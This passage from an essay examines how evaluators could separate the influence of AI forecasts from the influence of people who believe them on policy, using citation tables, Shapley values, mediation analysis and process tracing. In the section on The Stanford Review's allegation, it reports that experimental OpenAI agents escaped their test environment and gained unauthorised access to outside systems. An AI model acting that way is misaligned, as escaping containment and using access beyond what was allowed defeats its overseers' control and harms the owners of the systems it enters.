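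Overton also recommends caution, and its *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* advises users to concentrate on the qualitative side of the data, for example by looking for potential case studies. This is probably the best use of a citation to an AI forecast, since the citation gives a researcher the title of a document and often the name of an office to call.

### A hundred documents that agree with a forecast

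A citation count can be far from a forecast's true influence even if the index works perfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 policy documents agree with a forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 2035. Some agree because an official read the forecast. Others agree because the staff who drafted them had taken the view from the forecast years before. The rest would have been the same if the forecast had never existed.

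| Why the document agrees with the forecast | Cites it | Does not cite it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official read it and changed the document | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Staff who already held the view because of it wrote the document | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| The document owes it nothing | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The citation count is 10, but the forecast influenced 37 documents, 28 of them through people. The count includes three documents that cite the forecast only for decoration and misses 30 that the forecast influenced. Counting all 100 documents that agree with the forecast would be no better, because the forecast did not influence 63 of them.

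An evaluator who assumed that officials cite what they have read would conclude that reading the forecast had changed ten documents. The correct number is nine, but only three documents are in both groups. The evaluator has wrongly included seven documents and missed six, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. They would stop cancelling if citation habits changed. For example, if a new rule made staff in the second row cite their sources in half of their 28 documents, the citation count would double to 20, while the number of documents the forecast influenced would stay at 37.

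A real index would find fewer than ten. If 72% of the citing documents were public, as in New South Wales, and the software found 80% of the references in them, the count would be about six. The count would be zero for a forecast on a website that Overton does not index.

Some influence leaves no document, so it would not appear in the table. UPEN, a network of British universities that work with policymakers, lists informal advice on what not to do among the likely gaps in Overton's data. A forecast that persuades an official to drop a plan may have a large effect, but there will be no published plan to cite it.

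### When a citation records a person's influence

The four documents in the second row that cite the forecast are the easiest to misread. Suppose the employment minister's aide already believed a forecast when she took the job. When the finance ministry asks her what evidence supports a five-year retraining programme, she cites the report she remembers, and the index records a citation by the employment ministry.

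Nobody at the ministry changed their mind by reading the report, though an outsider would conclude from the citation that it had persuaded them. The citation is there because the aide got the job. If she had gone to work for a bank, the ministry might have published an options paper with neither the five-year programme nor the footnote.

The mistake matters to anyone deciding what to fund. A donor who sees the citation may pay for more reports and send them to more ministries, when the useful step was helping a reader of the first report get a job in government. A donor could also make the opposite mistake and credit a fellowship because a former fellow drafted the paper, although she could have first read the forecast at work that week. Knowing when she first read it would help to separate the two cases, but no citation index records that.

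### Think tanks that cite one another

Overton's database of policy documents includes work by officials, think tanks, large charities and, in general, anyone trying to influence a government policymaker, according to Crossref's *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents*. A think tank's report therefore counts as a policy document even if no policymaker reads it.

Suppose five think tanks each publish four reports in a year that cite the same forecast, and government departments cite it twice. The forecast then has 22 policy citations, 20 from organisations that want to influence government and two from government itself. The next year the think tanks publish another 20 reports, each citing three of the first 20. This adds 60 references between policy documents to the index. Someone who uses these links to trace the forecast will think it has spread widely, even though the think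 tanks may all be within a few streets of each other in Washington.

Figures from Murat and colleagues suggest that this is a practical concern. They found that 38.0% of think-tank documents cited another policy document, compared with only 7.4% of government ones. Their totals don't show how many of those references were to other think tanks. A think tank may cite another's report because it is the best work on the subject, but five reports by authors who all trust the same forecast are not five independent judgements that it is sound.

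Fellowships can add to the count in the same way. Horizon's junior fellows can be placed only at think tanks. If a fellow who already accepted a forecast cited it in a think tank report, the index would record a policy citation. That citation would reflect the fellow's placement and would not show whether an official had read the forecast.

Think tanks still belong in the account, because officials read their reports and documents written outside government sometimes influence policy. Academics in California cited the *International AI Safety Report* in their advice to Governor Gavin Newsom, and the state's AI law then referred to the academics. A count limited to direct citations in laws would miss the academics' citation of the report.

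Overton's filters make it easy to improve on a single total by reporting two government citations and 20 from think tanks separately. The government figure still needs checking by hand, because Murat and colleagues warn that the index classifies a document by the source Overton collected it from, which is not always its author. If a parliament's website publishes written evidence in which a forecaster quotes his own forecast, the index could count that evidence as a government document that cites him.

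## Can the effect of a document be separated from the effect of the people who believe it?

When a ministry's policy agrees with an AI forecast, an official may have read the forecast, or an aide who already believed it may have drafted the policy. The same group of people may also have paid for the forecast, written it and trained the aide. That group would then be a common cause of both the forecast and officials' agreement with it, and the policy would match the forecast even if nobody in the ministry had read it.

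A common cause can make a document that had no effect look influential. Suppose 100 ministries are considering the same rule on AI testing, and a donor has placed an adviser in 50 of them. The donor also pays for a forecast, whose authors brief 40 of the ministries with an adviser and ten of those without one. Half of the ministries with an adviser adopt the rule, compared with 10% of the others, whether or not they were briefed. As a result, 21 of the 50 briefed ministries adopt the rule, but only nine of the 50 unbriefed ones do. An evaluator comparing these figures would conclude that the forecast raised adoption by 24 percentage points, when it had no effect.

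She could find the mistake by looking only at ministries with an adviser. Half of these adopt the rule whether or not they were briefed: 20 of the 40 briefed ministries and five of the ten unbriefed ones. But she would have to know which ministries had advisers, and outsiders often don't know that.

### A community that produces forecasts and careers

Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a network that could be a common cause of this kind. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, have merged into one epistemic community concerned with AI safety. They studied four of its activities, which they say reinforce one another: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.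 They imagine a computer science student who reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. A similar path could also lead to a job in a ministry. If one community produces both the forecasts and the careers advice, an official who followed that path can agree with a forecast that had no influence on her.

In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the team's project started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business until it collapsed. The team looked at who was doing AI safety work, what those people had studied and which books they had in common. For a separate study, they asked people working on AI alignment what they did each day and how they knew they were making progress.

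Starting from a funder is a good way to find people connected by money, but it will miss anyone who reached the same views without the money. The paper also deliberately leaves out other communities that try to influence AI policy, so it can't show whether this one is unusually effective. It explains how beliefs spread among members but doesn't trace any forecast to a government decision.

The paper had less independent review than most journal articles. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*, whose editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. The editors were proud of this arrangement because earlier reviewers had called several papers too negative or too sweeping. Those objections may have been unfair, but reviewers who share an author's complaint are less likely to notice weaknesses in the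 argument.

Ahmed's observations suggest that evaluators should be cautious about inferring people's beliefs from connections such as grants. She told Hendrix that the Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that the professors had thought of the money as just another grant. She had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her that they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

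She was bolder about the community's effect on government, and told Hendrix that its influence on media and policy had been "extraordinarily effective". The paper concludes only that members' presence in industry, academia and policy organisations ensures them a continuing voice in the debate. A later article, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, cites the paper when it describes a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. The claim has become stronger as it has been repeated, but nobody has added evidence of what policy would have been without the community.

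Other writers have questioned how well the word "community" fits. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes Ahmed's team and accepts that the group exists, but thinks it is too fluid to define precisely. Its members come from many countries and professions, and some of them would lose money if governments restricted AI. Frazier also points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development had not slowed anything down.

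In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to dividing people into a safety camp that fears extinction and an ethics camp that worries about bias and inequality. They accept that many people in the safety camp belong to one epistemic community. But they list many questions on which opinions cut across the two camps, such as whether AI will soon do most paid work and whether open models are dangerous. They also note that the camps support many of the same policies. An official's vote to have companies test their models may therefore not show whether she was influenced by a forecast of catastrophe or by a study of biased hiring software.

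The size of the network also depends on where an evaluator draws its boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the field of AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on privacy and discrimination, although many of its researchers speak as if it covered only future catastrophes. An evaluator who adopts the broad definition would count a privacy lawyer in a ministry as a safety insider, which changes the measured effect of insiders without any change in government. It is safer to classify officials by what they have said they expect from AI.

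### The Stanford Review's allegation

In 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accused effective altruists of "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI. The accusation is about a political campaign, not a forecast, but the newspaper treats connections as evidence of influence, as critics of forecasters often do.

Its account begins in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a revised version of another AI bill. Within a week about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to slow the development of automated AI research. METR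 and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, published an investigation in August. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and issued a public warning, and days later Dario Amodei urged governments and companies to limit the pace of development.

Readers can check some of the ties the newspaper lists. Two nonprofits openly gave organisational support to the employees' letter. One of them, Encode AI, discloses money from funders that also support other AI safety groups. The newspaper also lists Anthropic among the largest sources of campaign money for both Lieu and Obernolte. Many of the other ties are past jobs, personal relationships and old accounts on an effective altruism forum. These details suggest that many of the people had social or professional circles in common, but not that they planned anything together.

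The newspaper presented no message, plan or draft from before the incident that would show premeditation, and it printed no reply from the people it accused. It did not claim that any of them caused the incident. People who had worried for years about AI systems escaping control would have reacted similarly without consulting one another. Shared beliefs can also be a common cause, making separate decisions look coordinated.

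The best evidence of planning comes from Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced the resignation on X. Three accounts, including that of Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, reposted the announcement within 15 minutes, although Coxon's account was new and had no followers. Coxon evidently arranged the interview in advance, and he may well have told sympathisers when to expect the post. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and readers of the interview could have looked for his account. The announcement also came about seven weeks after the two bills, so it can't explain them.

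Lieu's bill would be a better case for studying influence. Two days is very little time to write a bill from nothing, so some of the text probably existed before the incident. Earlier drafts might show who wanted a shutdown requirement and what they had been reading. The newspaper quoted a press release in which Lieu cited the incident. The newspaper also called him the first member of Congress to draft a bill in direct response to it, but did not report who had worked on the text.

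### Sharing the credit

Even someone with perfect information could rightly credit the same result to both a document and a person. Suppose a policy's chance of adoption depends on whether a forecast is available and whether the ministry has a sympathetic insider, an official who already agrees with the forecast. The figures in this example are invented.

| | No insider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10% | 30% |
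| Forecast | 20% | 70% |

The forecast alone adds 10 percentage points and the insider alone adds 20. Together they add 60, which is 30 more than the sum. That is plausible because an insider knows when the minister will have time to read a report, and a report carries more authority than an aide's opinion.

Suppose a ministry has both the forecast and the insider, and the chance of adoption is 70%. Without the forecast it would fall to 30%, so the forecaster can claim 40 points. Without the insider it would fall to 20%, so the fellowship that placed her can claim 50. Both claims are correct, but they add up to 90 points, while the total gain was only 60, from 10% with neither to 70% with both. Each claim includes the 30 points that required the forecast and the insider together.

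The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves among its members. An evaluator imagines the contributors arriving in every possible order, notes what each adds on arrival, and averages each contributor's results. The forecast adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, for an average of 25. The insider adds 20 points if first and 50 if second, for an average of 35. The two shares add up to 60, the combined effect of the forecast and the insider.

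The rule is a convention for dividing credit, and other conventions would be as consistent with the facts. It gives both orders of arrival equal weight even if the insider arrived three years before the forecast. It splits the 30 joint points equally, though someone might reasonably give more to whichever contributor was harder to replace. The split also depends on which contributors are listed. Suppose one donor paid for both the forecast and the fellowship, and neither would have existed without the money. If the donor is added to the list, Shapley's rule gives the donor 25 points, the forecast 15 and the insider 20. The forecast loses 10 points of credit, although its effect on the policy is unchanged.

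These shares are also not much help in deciding what to fund next. Publishing a forecast adds 40 points where the ministry already has an insider and 10 where it doesn't. A donor who relied on the average of 25 would underestimate the effect with an insider and overestimate it without one.

### When the forecast recruits the insider

In the table, the insider's presence doesn't depend on the forecast, but some people enter government because they read a forecast. Suppose that publication raises the chance that the ministry has a sympathetic insider from 20% to 50%. Without publication, the chance of adoption is 80% of 10% plus 20% of 30%, or 14%. With publication, it is half of 20% plus half of 70%, or 45%. The total effect of publishing is 31 percentage points.

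Statisticians use mediation analysis to divide a document's total effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, here the recruitment of an insider, and the part that doesn't.

| Part of the effect | How to calculate it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Publish the forecast, but leave the chance of an insider at 20%. Adoption rises from 14% to 30%. | 16 points |
| Through people | Raise the chance of an insider to 50%, but give the ministry no forecast to use. Adoption rises from 14% to 20%. | 6 points |
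| The two together | Subtract both parts from the total of 31. | 9 points |

The calculation for people describes an odd situation, as if a student had read the forecast, believed it and joined the ministry, and then every copy had disappeared, leaving her with no report to show the minister. The 9 joint points come from ministries where publication both brought in an insider and gave her a report to use.

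The direct effect can still depend on people. In a fifth of cases the ministry would have had an insider anyway, and the forecast adds 40 points there because she can use it. Those cases supply 8 of the 16 direct points. How to assign the 9 joint points is also a matter of convention. From the same data, one analyst could count them as direct and report that about 80% of the effect was direct, while another could attribute them to the people and report that about half was.

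To estimate these quantities for real ministries, an evaluator needs cases of all four kinds in the adoption table. She also has to assume that she has measured every important factor of the following kinds:

1. Factors that affect both publication and adoption. Forecasters may publish when they hear that a minister is already planning a rule.
2. Factors that affect both publication and the presence of an insider, such as a donor who pays for both.
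3. Factors that affect both the presence of an insider and adoption. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI bill and then decided to hire a specialist, so his own interest in AI explains both.

Separating the two effects also assumes that publication doesn't set off anything else that affects both hiring and adoption. Better measurement may not help if this assumption is false. For example, a forecast that makes headlines could lead a ministry to recruit AI staff and also lead voters to demand a rule, and standard methods can't then separate the insider's effect from that of the headlines.

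If the forecast went to randomly chosen ministries, the first two problems would largely disappear. The others would remain because insiders would not have been randomly assigned to ministries.

### Investigating a single decision

Most AI policies are adopted or rejected only once, so an investigator usually has a single case and cannot average over many. The employment minister in the earlier example approved a five-year retraining programme instead of a one-year pilot. Suppose her aide, while still a student, had come to believe the report's 2032 forecast for office work. The investigator wants to know whether the report changed the minister's mind, the aide steered her towards the longer programme, or the finance ministry had insisted on five years all along.

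| Method | What it could show | Evidence against the document | Evidence against the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | Where the chain from forecast to decision holds or breaks | The minister chose five years before she met the report | The aide had no hand in the options |
| Records requests | Who sent what to whom, and when | The files hold no copy or summary from before the decision | The five-year plan was in the files before the aide arrived |
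| Interviews | Why officials hold a view, and since when | They held it before publication | Officials who never dealt with the aide had proposed the same plan |
| Comparing drafts | When a figure or phrase entered the text | The figure appears before publication, or matches another source | Someone else added the decisive passage |
| Timing | Whether policy changed after publication or a staff move | The change began before publication, or never came | The policy stays the same when the aide arrives and leaves |

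Process tracing is the general method, and the others mostly supply evidence for it. The investigator lists the steps that each explanation requires and looks for traces that one explanation predicts and its rivals don't. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that the report changed the minister's mind. She thinks she has a 60% chance of finding a summary of it in the minister's papers if it did, and a 20% chance if it didn't, since ministers receive many summaries that they ignore. The probability that the report changed the minister's mind then rises to 75% if she finds a summary and falls to 33% if she searches and doesn't find one.

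Some traces are more decisive. If the report changed the minister's plan, she must have encountered it, at least second-hand, before she made the change. A note from before that encounter in which she asks for five years would therefore rule out this explanation. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which eliminates an explanation that fails but only slightly supports one that passes. A note in her handwriting that reads "make it five years, see the 2032 estimate" would be a smoking gun, but its absence would mean little, because few ministers leave such notes.

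Records requests work best when they ask for dated drafts and the emails around them. When asked about Ursula von der Leyen's speech, the European Commission named sources for her claim but did not say who had proposed the line or whether anyone had consulted the sources beforehand. Successive drafts could have shown some of this. But such records are hard to get. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, where many of the AI fellows work, and it lets agencies withhold much of their internal advice. The lack of an email also does not prove that a minister never saw a document, since an aide may have handed over a printed copy.

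If the investigator begins an interview by asking whether the report was influential, officials may agree out of politeness. She should first ask what they expected from AI, when they came to expect it and what persuaded them, and mention the report only at the end. Their memories will still be unreliable, and some will have reasons to exaggerate or conceal the aide's part, so dated writing is better evidence. For example, Ben Buchanan argued in print for the importance of computing power before he joined the White House, so his colleagues there cannot have given him that view. Officials who lost the argument are also worth interviewing, because they have less reason to protect the minister's account.

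Draft comparison depends on details that two writers would be unlikely to produce independently, such as an odd number, a mistake or an unusual definition. If the options paper says "half of office work by the end of 2032", the wording probably came from the report, whereas "rapid progress in AI" could have come from anywhere. A match shows that the wording was passed on, but not by whom. The aide may have written down the estimate from memory for a minister who never saw the report, and if the report's author also helped with the options paper, the match may reflect only the author's habits. If a draft written before the report was published already contains the wording, that is good evidence that the report was not the source, unless the ministry received an advance copy.

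### Using time to tell them apart

Publication and staff moves happen on known dates, so an investigator can look for changes after each. The mover design does this with many staff at once. To study a document, the investigator can compare ministries that already had an insider when it was published with ministries that had none. In the invented figures, publication raises adoption by 40 points where there is an insider and by 10 where there isn't. If nothing else differs between the ministries, the 30-point gap is what the insider adds to the document's effect. If publication had the same effect in both groups, the document's effect would not seem to depend on an insider.

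Timing can be misleading when two changes happen at the same time. Authors tend to publish just before a summit or a vote, when ministers would have acted anyway, and a new minister often brings new aides. Slow effects are also easy to miss. Some American school districts took about eight years to drop DARE after the evaluations, so a study of the first few months would have found that the evaluations had no effect.

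The timing of a campaign that Belfield describes can help separate the effect of a document from the effect of the people who believe it. Researchers and activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013, and by the end of that year governments had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The campaign's best-known document, an open letter that some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 2020, came out in July 2015. The letter came too late to have caused governments to open the talks, but the people who lobbied diplomats may have helped. After 2015 the effects are harder to separate, because the campaigners used open letters, videos and private conversations with diplomats at the same time.

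Revisions offer another test, since forecasters often change their dates. Suppose a new edition of a report changes its estimate from 2032 to 2040. A ministry that relies on the report should revisit its five-year programme, but an aide who adopted the earlier forecast as a student may keep planning for 2032 because she stopped following the forecasters years ago. If the ministry changes nothing, it may now be relying on her belief, or the programme may always have had other justifications. An interview could help to distinguish these explanations if it takes place soon after the revision.

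### An experiment on AI forecasts

No published study seems to have separated the two effects for an AI forecast, but an experiment could answer part of the question. A researcher could offer a briefing on one forecast to a random half of congressional offices, using the random assignment that Jonas Hjort's team used with Brazilian mayors, and ensure that this half included offices with and without an AI fellow. She would first ask staff when they expected human-level AI, so that she could classify offices by stated belief rather than by the fellow's sponsor. After the briefing, she would record the number and direction of each office's AI bills, hearing questions and amendments.

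The main practical difficulty is the small number of fellows. Suppose 400 offices have no fellow and 30 have one, and the true chances of acting are those in the adoption table. The researcher would estimate the 30-point gap with a margin of error of about 34 points, so she could not confidently distinguish it from zero. Cutting the margin to 20 points would require about 90 offices with fellows. Even if she found that briefings worked better in offices with a fellow, she could not conclude that the fellow was the reason, because fellows choose their hosts and may prefer members who already care about AI. Combining several years of fellows would enlarge the sample, but an AI forecast might be out of date before she had enough of them.
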